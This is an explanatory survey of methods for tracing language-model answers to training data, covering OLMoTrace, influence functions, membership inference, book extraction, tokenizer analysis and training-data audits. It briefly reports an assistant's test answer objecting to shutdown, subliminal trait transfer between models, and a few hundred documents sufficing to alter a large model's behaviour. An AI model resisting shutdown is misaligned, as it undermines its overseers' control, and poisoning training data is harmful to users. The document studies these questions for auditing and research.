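*Verifiable by Design* (2024) describes a way to train models to quote their pretraining data. An exact quotation is easier to check than a title because a reader can search for it. But a match shows only that the words appear in the corpus, possibly in many documents.

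### Whether readers need the origin

Most readers want to know whether a claim is true, and a good source is enough for that. Someone checking Darwin's date needs a reliable page that gives it, and would gain little from a list of the thousands of pages the model learned it from. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and show contradictions between sources. Developers could do this without tracing claims back to the training data.

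A source chosen because it agrees with an answer is weak evidence for that answer. The web contains pages that support almost any claim, so a model can often find one for a false answer. A reader who opens the link sees that the page agrees, but not which pages the model passed over. Also showing sources that contradict the answer would help, if the model identifies them correctly and reports them fairly.

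The origin of an answer also matters when a reader wants to challenge its reasoning. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) studies legal answers in which a model can name a real and accurate authority that its verdict does not depend on. If a lawyer showed that the authority does not apply to the case, the model might still reach the same verdict.

Checkable evidence also helps only the people who check it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Knowing an answer's origin would not make the other users more careful, but it would let an auditor find problems on their behalf.

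For most factual questions, the case for providing checkable evidence is stronger than the case for tracing an answer's origin. It is weaker when many pages repeat a claim from a single source. For example, a link to a machine manufacturer's website can support an official Chinese phrase without showing that the phrase came from a party newspaper. Developers also need the origin to remove the cause of an error, as do publishers who want to know whether a model used their work. To find it, they have to examine the training data with tools such as OLMoTrace, which searches for matching text, or influence functions, which estimate each document's effect.

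## Tracing an answer when the corpus is open

Anyone can download and search the training data of a few language models. Among the best documented are the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In April 2025, Ai2 added a tool called OLMoTrace to its public chatbot, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the Olmo 3 release included it too. When a user presses a button below an answer, the tool highlights phrases that appear word for word in the training data and lists documents that contain them. In *OLMOTRACE*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens across all stages of training for the largest Olmo 2 model.

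### How OLMoTrace searches trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take too long, so the developers sort it in advance. They treat the text from each token to the end of the corpus as one entry, put the entries in alphabetical order, and store the position where each one starts in an index called a suffix array. Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, like dictionary words that begin with the same letters. To find a phrase, the computer checks the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of entries.

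The tool needs only one search to find the longest match from a given starting point, even though the match's length isn't known in advance. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and soon attracted pigeons". Starting at "The", the tool looks up the whole sentence. The corpus does not contain it, but the search ends at the place where the sentence would be in the sorted list. The entry that shares the longest opening with the sentence must be directly before or after that place. If that entry begins "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle", the match ends at "Fair". The tool runs the searches for all starting points in parallel.

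The tool then drops any match that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or cuts a word in two. It scores each remaining match for rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A match of three tokens that each make up one in a hundred tokens of that data scores one in a million. If each token is ten times as rare, the match scores one in a billion. Longer matches and rarer words therefore lower the score. The tool keeps the matches with the lowest scores, about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.

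For each match it fetches up to ten documents, picking at random if there are more. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that counts the words a document shares with the question and answer and gives rare words more weight. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, after comparing its ratings with a human expert's (the correlation was 0.73). The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, which means they were on the right topic. In more than a third of cases, the first document a user sees is about something else, is too general or says too little.

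### A false claim and its likely source

A 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. Liu (2025) reports in *Going beyond open data* that OLMoTrace found the false date in the model's post-training examples. The developers then removed such dates from the post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter model.

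The case is convincing because the date could have come from few other places. Pages written before 2023 are unlikely to describe a model whose knowledge ends in August of that year. But Liu says only that the model "may have learned" the date from those examples, and does not report retraining the model without them.

Other matches are much weaker evidence. Anthropic had studied how a Claude model internally adds 36 and 59. According to GeekWire, Ai2 found the same sum and its answer, 95, several times in its own training data, which suggests that a model might repeat the answer from memory. But there are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a corpus of trillions of tokens probably contains most of them. The search would find a match whether the model had copied the answer or calculated it.

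### What word-for-word search misses

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes of an answer or evidence for it. Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) show why with an example in *InfiniSearch*. They asked an Olmo 2 model about vicarious trauma, the harm that people can suffer from helping trauma victims. The answer listed "symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout", and OLMoTrace returned documents that had similar wording but were about perfectionism, doctors' mental health, and nicotine and caffeine.

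The researchers' own tool, InfiniSearch, searches the same corpus for more than exact matches. A language model suggests related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma, and the tool then searches for documents that combine them. The researchers split a paragraph of the answer into eleven claims and found that the top document for each claim generally supported it. When they ranked both tools' documents together, OLMoTrace's best document came about 85th on average.

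This was a single answer, and the ranking model was part of InfiniSearch. The tool is also slow, typically taking 33 seconds for the first stage of a search on a test index less than 1% the size of the Olmo 2 corpus. Its documents are more useful for checking a claim, but they may not be the ones the model learned it from.

OLMoTrace can highlight a phrase that no document contains, because it joins overlapping matches. If one page has "built for the 1962 World's Fair" and another has "the 1962 World's Fair in Seattle", the user sees one long highlight. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a variant that joins two matches only if the corpus contains the combined text.

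A few changed words can also hide the true source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer code, where variables can be renamed without changing what the program does. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 files, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and used OLMoTrace and their own tool, HybridSourceTracker, to look for the original files. HybridSourceTracker represents code as vectors, selects the 100 files most similar to the fragment, and ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with it.

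The table gives each tool's mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the right file always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

| Length of fragment in tokens | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26.1% | 10.5% | +15.6 |
| 15 | 31.4% | 35.0% | −3.6 |
| 30 | 39.2% | 68.9% | −29.7 |
| 60 | 44.3% | 89.6% | −45.3 |
| 120 | 53.4% | 95.4% | −42.0 |
| 240 | 59.1% | 98.2% | −39.1 |
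| 480 | 67.3% | 99.3% | −32.0 |

Each new name interrupts a match. A fragment of seven tokens rarely contains a new name, but longer fragments contain enough of them that only short pieces of text match, and many other files contain those pieces too. Gurioli and colleagues call their test of OLMoTrace preliminary, and they took the fragments from existing files instead of a model's output. Still, paraphrased prose should cause the same problem, because a model that learns a claim from one page and restates it in different words leaves no distinctive text for OLMoTrace to match.

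### How influence functions work

To look for causes, researchers can compare documents by their effect on the model's weights instead of by their wording. An influence function estimates how much some quantity f, such as the log-probability of an answer, would change if a document z counted slightly more in training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula as

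influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights.

- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the document's training penalty. It has one number per weight, which gives the rate at which the penalty would change if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign.
- **H⁻¹** is the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves in each direction. Where the curve is steep, the other documents hold the weights in place, and one more document can barely move them.
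- **∇f(θ)ᵀ** measures how strongly the answer's log-probability depends on each weight. A document that changes only weights irrelevant to the answer gets a score near zero.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose it learns from 100 numbers that average 5, and the penalty for a number x is ½(θ − x)², where θ is the weight. The best weight is then the average, 5. For a new number, 15, the gradient is 5 − 15 = −10. The curvature is 1, and if f is the weight itself, ∇f is also 1, so the influence is 10. Dividing by 100, the number of training examples, gives a predicted increase of 0.1 in the weight. The new average is 515/101, or about 5.099, which is very close to the predicted 5.1.

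A language model's Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. With 52 billion weights, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The largest model previously studied with influence functions had 300 million weights. Grosse and colleagues approximated the Hessian layer by layer, which let them study a model with 52 billion, but they could still search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

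In one of their test answers, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, such as Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. That passage shared few words with the answer, so a text-matching search would probably have missed it.

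Influence was generally spread over many passages, so no single document explained an answer. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer.

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that only one set of weights achieves it. Neither is true of large models, and earlier studies found that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimated the narrower effect of adding a document while keeping the model close to its finished weights and outputs. They checked their approximation against this quantity, not against retraining. They analyzed only pretraining, although the assistant's answers also depended on later training.

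### Influential documents that do not state the fact

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire corpus to trace a model's answers in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers and compares it with the gradient for an answer. The compressed gradients take up 87 terabytes. TrackStar scales the gradients to the same magnitude because otherwise long, irrelevant passages often rank highest.

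The researchers took 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and retrieved ten passages for each. A separate model judged whether each passage stated the fact. To measure a passage's influence, the researchers trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed.

| Method of choosing passages | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
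|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Text search was much better at finding passages that stated a fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. Measuring the change in the model favors TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar selects passages using gradients, which describe what one small training step would do. But TrackStar also had the larger effect in a smaller test, where training on Wikipedia sentences already known to state the facts raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's passages.

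Many of the influential passages seem to support a guess. The model correctly said that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a political scientist in California named Alemayehu. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia and answered with its capital. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Other results look like noise, such as a podcast page about comics for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

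The researchers also traced 1,592 answers marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Most of the other influential passages shared only part of a name or another detail with the question or answer. This suggests that many false answers do not come from a page that makes the same false claim, and that deleting a bad source would not correct them.

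The passages TrackStar identified as influential stated the fact more often as models got larger and trained on more text, so the gap may be smaller in today's models. But TrackStar uses only the finished weights, so it can give low scores to the pages that taught the model a fact. This can happen with a common fact the model learned early in training, after which further pages about it barely change the weights.

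### From single answers to broad abilities

More recently, researchers have used influence functions to study which kinds of text support an ability. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of Olmo 3 by Glenn Matlin, Chandreyi Chakraborty and others. They sampled 5.68 million documents, less than 0.5% of the corpus, from 576 combinations of topic and format, and estimated how much each combination contributed to performance on four benchmarks.

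The model's answers to questions about people's feelings and intentions depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support pages and question-and-answer threads. To test whether the link was causal, the researchers trained the model to "unlearn" the most influential literary documents. Its score on these questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category.

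The random comparison makes this better evidence than the influence scores alone, but unlearning a document is an imperfect substitute for training without it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that behavior suppressed by unlearning can return, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. A result for a whole category also doesn't show a user which page led to a particular answer.

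In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train a finished model slightly toward an answer and slightly away from it, then measure how its loss on each training text changes. They report better results than earlier methods on measures of influence, but describe finding the most influential data as a "fundamental open problem".

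### Retraining without the documents

The direct test is to remove the suspected documents, retrain the model from scratch, and see whether its answer changes. Models trained on the same text can still differ by chance, for example because of their random starting weights, so a fair test needs several training runs with the documents and several without.

Each comparison also tests only one set of documents, and with ten suspected sources there are 1,023 possible sets to remove. Removing one document at a time can be misleading. If ten pages contain a date and any nine are enough for the model to learn it, removing any single page would have no effect, even though the model learned the date from those pages. Adding up the influence scores of individual documents doesn't solve this, because the total may differ from the effect of removing them all.

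Such tests take too much computing power for most large models. Ai2 spent another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, to extend one stage of Olmo 3's post-training. Chang and colleagues used a single extra training step because even one pretraining run takes so much computation. Continuing a finished model's training on selected text, as in the experiment with Chinese state media, takes far less, but it shows what the text can do when added late, not what it did during the original training.

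Retraining is practical with small models, and it can show that influence scores are misleading. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and others looked for the causes of toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens. Leaving out the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Leaving out half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

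Influence functions helped to find the cause of the toxicity only after the researchers stopped treating each document as a single unit. The document scores had combined the effects of toxic passages, common function words and unusual tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead suppressed the influence of small clusters of tokens, about 2% of the total, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. This also worked in models with up to a billion parameters.

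### What reading a corpus can miss

Some training text affects a model in ways that a reader would not expect from its content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They then train a second model on 10,000 of these lists, without telling it anything about cats. In some cases, when asked for its favorite animal, the second model answers "cats" far more often than it did before training.

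Searching the lists for "cat" would find nothing, and a person reading them would see only numbers. The signal seems to lie in which digits the first model produced. Another group found that the effect disappeared when training skipped the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed.

Nief and colleagues found that a model can pick up a preference from number lists written by another model, but that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In one experiment, a Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on number lists from a model with a preference for wolves, the share rose to as much as 50.4%, depending on the size of the LoRA addition. It was only about 13% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction that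 the model had seen during training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

Subliminal learning probably does not explain most slants a model acquires in pretraining, because pretraining changes all the weights. It could matter more in post-training, where developers often use text written by other models. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's service, but OpenAI does not disclose the details of that process.

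Harmful text can also be readable but too rare for anyone to notice. Researchers have found that a few hundred documents can alter the behavior of a large model. Three hundred documents would be about one in ten million of the web pages in Olmo 3's final mix. A random sample as large as the Georgia Tech team's would contain, on average, no more than one or two of them. An auditor who has a suspicious answer could find them with OLMoTrace if the model repeats their wording, but would otherwise have to know what to search for.

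## Testing a model whose training data is secret

OLMoTrace and influence functions need the training data, which the makers of the leading chatbots do not release. Outsiders can still prompt these chatbots and study their answers. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, they can also see the probability the model assigns to each token. Many companies publish their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that customers can estimate costs.

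### Testing for a single document

Training lowers the penalty −log p on the text a model is trained on, so an unusually low penalty on a document suggests that the model was trained on it. Researchers call tests based on this idea membership inference. The simplest test flags a document if its loss, the average penalty over its tokens, is below a threshold. This mostly flags predictable text, such as a standard copyright notice, which has a low loss in any good model whether or not the corpus contained that particular copy.

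A better test allows for how predictable the text is by using a reference model that has not read the document:

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

If a parish history has a loss of 3.1 under the reference model and 2.9 under the tested one, it scores 0.2. The test flags documents with high scores.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried both tests and three others on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public. It measured success by the AUC, the chance that a test rates a random training document as more like training text than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. No test reached 0.6 except on computer code. One likely reason is that the models were trained on a huge corpus and went through each text only about once. Another is that unseen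 documents resemble training documents. For example, 41% of the seven-word sequences in unseen medical papers also appear in the Pile.

Earlier papers reported AUCs above 0.7, but the unseen texts they used were newer than the training texts. Duan and colleagues reproduced this effect with Wikipedia articles and the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Test | AUC, unseen articles from the same period | AUC, unseen articles from August 2023 onward |
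|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Loss compared with a reference model | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Loss on the least likely tokens only | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Loss divided by the text's compressed size | 0.52 | 0.61 |

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked the third of these tests by replacing the training articles with old articles that the model had not been trained on. The AUC was still 0.7 because the test was distinguishing old articles from new ones.

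Stronger tests do somewhat better. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of their datasets, to compare models trained on a given text with models that were not. Even with 128 reference models, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data. When they trained a model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. The method can therefore work, but a single pass over the data leaves little for it to detect.

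*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best tests had an average AUC of 0.68, and scores stopped improving above 13 billion parameters. When the unseen texts differed in kind from the training texts, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

### Why most flagged documents can be false alarms

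An auditor cannot work out from an AUC how many flagged documents were really in the training data. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this number in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* by repeating a 50-billion-token stage of Olmo 2's training. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. As a reference, they used Ai2's released model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions and is a closer match than any real auditor would have.

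When a document new to the model was included once in its training data, it gained more probability than its partner, which was left out, in 85% of pairs. Training on a document once therefore does have a measurable effect. But with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the included ones.

Suppose an auditor checks 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The test correctly flags 3.8% of the 200, or about 8. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,800, or 998, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents were in the training data. If half of the 100,000 had been in the training data, the test would flag 1,900 correctly and 500 wrongly, and 79% of its flags would be right. A flag can be nearly worthless or fairly good evidence, depending on how likely it was, before the test, that the document was in the training data.

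The test detects documents much more often when the model has been trained on them repeatedly. It detected 6% of scientific papers after the model had trained on them once, 14% after twice, 41% after four times and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to detect, and with a threshold set for them alone, the test detected 52% after the model had trained on them once.

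Membership inference is therefore weakest on the text that matters most for thinly supported claims. A model was probably trained on the page about the chapel organ only once, if at all, and a negative result would barely change the odds that the page was in its training data. Duan and colleagues also found that small changes to a training document's wording tend to make the tests classify it as unseen. A negative result on one page doesn't show whether the model learned the same claim from another.

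### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper or novelist usually wants to know whether a model was trained on a body of work, so weak evidence from many documents can be combined. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average gap between paired documents was 0.71 standard deviations. Averaging over n pairs divides the noise by √n, so with 13 pairs the gap is 0.71 × √13, or about 2.6 standard errors. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would then detect the training 80% of the time.

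Maini and colleagues developed a version of this called dataset inference. It requires the suspect texts and comparable texts that the model cannot have read, such as an author's unpublished drafts. The tester divides each set in two and runs many membership tests on the first halves to find the combination that best separates suspect from unseen text. The tester then applies that combination to the second halves and checks whether the scores of the suspect and unseen texts differ by more than chance. On the Pile, the method needed about 1,000 passages and distinguished training text from unseen text in every subset, with no false positives.

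Comparable unseen text is hard to find. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that authors seldom set any aside, and that even randomly chosen posts by a single blogger can differ from the rest of the blog. Banaei and colleagues found that the scientific papers they inserted also raised the probability of papers they had not inserted, and that this shared increase was larger than the extra gain from being inserted. When they used mismatched text, comparing 13 unseen papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers. A newspaper could likewise get a positive result because a model had trained on its rivals' articles.

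In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three methods of testing whether a model had trained on a given collection of text. They used 25 models, and 201 of the 335 results with known answers were correct. Maini and colleagues' method wrongly indicated that Olmo 2 had trained on questions from MMLU and from DROP, a reading test, apparently because the practice questions differ from the test questions used for comparison. A second method, which generates artificial text for comparison, did worse than guessing when it had 2,000 documents to learn from, with 12 of 32 cases right. It was right in 23 of 32 when it had nearly all of the data. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot yet replace transparent records of the data.

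Most of these methods also need token probabilities, which the leading commercial models do not provide. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a version that uses only a model's written responses. This version checks which of two sets of reference models gives more similar responses.

For an auditor interested in bias, a reliable positive result would show that a particular outlet's archive was in the training data, but not how much the archive influenced the model's answers.

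### Completing a passage from memory

A model that continues a distinctive passage word for word was almost certainly trained on it. The audit of Chinese state media used this to look for party phrases in commercial models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) applied it to 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage with the exact next 50 tokens, and counted the passage as memorised if this was at least 0.1%. That is a demanding standard because it requires an average probability of about 87% for each token.

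To check for false positives, the researchers tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, on older books. The only hits were widely quoted passages and boilerplate such as copyright notices. These results made it reasonable to test models with undisclosed training data, and the researchers concluded that DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had trained on at least parts of some of the books.

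A model's ability to complete a passage does not show which copy of the text it was trained on. Phi 4 could complete lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that appear in a book it had not trained on, because both texts are widely available on the web.

A miss is even less informative. All three models in the table below trained on both books. The figures give the share of each book that lies within passages the model would complete at least 1% of the time.

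| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

A low average can also hide extensive memorisation of individual books. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained these books, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that some commercial models could also reproduce large parts of certain books from memory, although most trials yielded 10% or less.

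Hayes and colleagues found no link between whether membership inference detects a text and whether the model can recite it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores for one of their models, 713 had been in the training data, and the model had almost no chance of reproducing any of them. Completion tests therefore suit slogans, scripts and famous books, but will rarely reveal a fact that appeared only once in the training data.

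### Estimating the mixture from a tokenizer

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a way to use the tokenizer to estimate what share of a corpus is in Arabic or consists of computer code, which none of these tests shows. To build a tokenizer, a developer usually runs a program that starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text into one token, and repeats. The tokenizer stores the merges in order. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which indicates a lot of code.

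Each merge limits what the sample can have contained. Suppose that at some step, "t" followed by "h" makes up 3% of all pairs in English and 1% in Python code, while two consecutive spaces make up 1% in English and 5% in Python. If the tokenizer merged the spaces first, and a is the share of Python in the sample, then

5a + 1(1 − a) ≥ 1a + 3(1 − a)

which means that a is at least one third. Thousands of merges give many such inequalities, and a computer finds the mixture that violates them least.

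The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures of text. With 112 languages, the estimated shares were typically off by about 0.01 percentage points. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was a little over one percentage point. These tests used samples from the same sources as the tokenizers' training data, and outsiders will not have such samples for a commercial product.

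"Data Mixture Inference" estimates that the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English. It puts the share of code at 63% for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and the share of text in languages other than English at 39% for GPT-4o's. These figures describe the tokenizer's training sample, which may differ from the model's own training data. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so those merges aren't evidence about Meta's data.

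The method can reveal that a language is scarce in the training data, a sign that coverage may be thin and that answers may rely on text in other languages. It cannot identify who wrote the text in that language or which facts the text omits.

### Changing one detail in the prompt

An auditor can test a model's answers directly by comparing prompts that differ in only one feature, such as the language of a question, the name on a job application or the dialect of a tweet. A consistent difference between the answers must then come from that feature or something closely tied to it. Names need particular care because they also suggest age and social class. An auditor should use many names for each group, or the result may reflect one unusual name.

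Detecting a small difference requires many answers. Suppose a model recommends 50% of applicants with one set of names and 47% with another. With n answers per set, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so the auditor needs about 2,200 answers per set for a three-point gap to equal two standard errors. A pilot with 100 answers per set has a standard error of about seven points and would probably miss the gap.

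PopQA and PhantomBench, described earlier, apply much the same design to thin coverage, with obscure or invented names in place of familiar ones.

### Why the cause stays hidden

If the three-point gap is real, it could come from negative text about people with the second set of names, a lack of text about them, raters' preferences, or instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Any of these could produce the same 50% and 47%, so asking more questions of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause.

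Separating the causes requires experiments that outsiders usually can't run on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues trained copies of an open model.

Passing an audit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because post-training may have changed only the answers to the kinds of questions auditors ask, as the covert dialect stereotypes in GPT-3.5 suggest. Traces of individual documents can survive post-training too. After Banaei and colleagues put their model through Olmo 2's full post-training, 89% of the average effect of training on a document remained. They measured the probability the model assigned to a text, not bias, but their result is a reason to doubt that post-training erases what a model learned earlier.

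Passing an audit means more if the auditor keeps some prompts secret, so that the developer cannot train on them, and tests for bias both directly and indirectly. A bias that nobody thought to test for would still go undetected.

### Audits with access to the training data

Many of these questions become much easier to answer if an auditor can examine the corpus, which the developer can allow without publishing it. The auditor could work on the developer's computers, search and classify documents there, and take away only a report. The auditor could count left- and right-leaning documents, as Ceron and colleagues did in open corpora. The auditor could also compare the corpus with an outside list of newspapers or languages to find what is missing, and check whether a hundred pages that state a claim are independent or copies of one article.

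A more limited arrangement would let outsiders send queries and receive only counts. They could ask how many documents mention both the chapel and its organ, and how many websites those documents come from. The counts could overstate the support for the date, because a document can mention both without giving it.

Counts can also expose private text, since a person could confirm that a private letter is in the corpus by searching for longer and longer phrases. The usual protection is to withhold or blur small counts, but users need those counts to see that a claim has thin support. Developers could partly solve this by publishing aggregate figures, such as the singleton rate for birthdays, which would not identify anyone.

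In both arrangements, the auditor has to trust that the corpus shown is the one the developer used. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure a developer can use to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes an earlier scheme, proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. The verifier repeats the training for some intervals and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. Repeating every interval would mean training the whole model again, but a verifier who repeated only a tenth of them would have at most a 10% chance of noticing 300 documents that the developer used in a single interval and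 left off the record.

Choi and colleagues add checks that need less computation. The developer commits in advance to the random seed that it will use in training, which makes it harder to invent a false record later. The verifier also looks for a temporary effect of training, in which a model fits recent training text unusually well. Copies of the model saved during training help because this effect fades. Banaei and colleagues found that, for documents inserted early in their training run, the effect at the end was at most 21% of its peak. In experiments, Choi and colleagues' checks caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all the known attacks on proof-of-learning.

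| Kind of access | What it could answer about bias | What it could answer about thin coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the corpus | Which outlets, languages and views dominate, and which are missing | Whether the pages behind a claim really state it, and whether they are independent |
| Counts only | How often a group's name appears near particular words | How many documents and websites connect a name with an answer |
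| Proof of training data | Whether the developer concealed a one-sided source | Whether the documents the auditor counted are the ones the model read |

A proof does not show whether the data is accurate or balanced, so it is useful mainly with one of the other two. Developers also have commercial reasons to refuse, because the verifier may need to see the weights and the training record. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on such proofs as at an early stage and observed that developers typically made general, unverifiable claims about their data.

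## Disclosure rules and what published summaries reveal

Few outsiders can inspect a commercial corpus, so most people depend on what its developer publishes. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard document in which a dataset's creators would record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses suit it, much as makers of electronic components publish the properties of each part. Datasheets and the similar "model cards" for finished models were voluntary, and many developers skipped them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which only 44.2% of models had a card.

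The largest companies have recently become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, close to the average of 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

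Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions in 2025 and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, and some companies stopped publishing facts they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects, and this is the usual argument for requiring it by law.

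### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format. The template mainly addresses copyright and privacy, but the Commission also wants companies that build on a model to be able to judge how diverse its data is. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but it need not cover documents that a system retrieves while answering.

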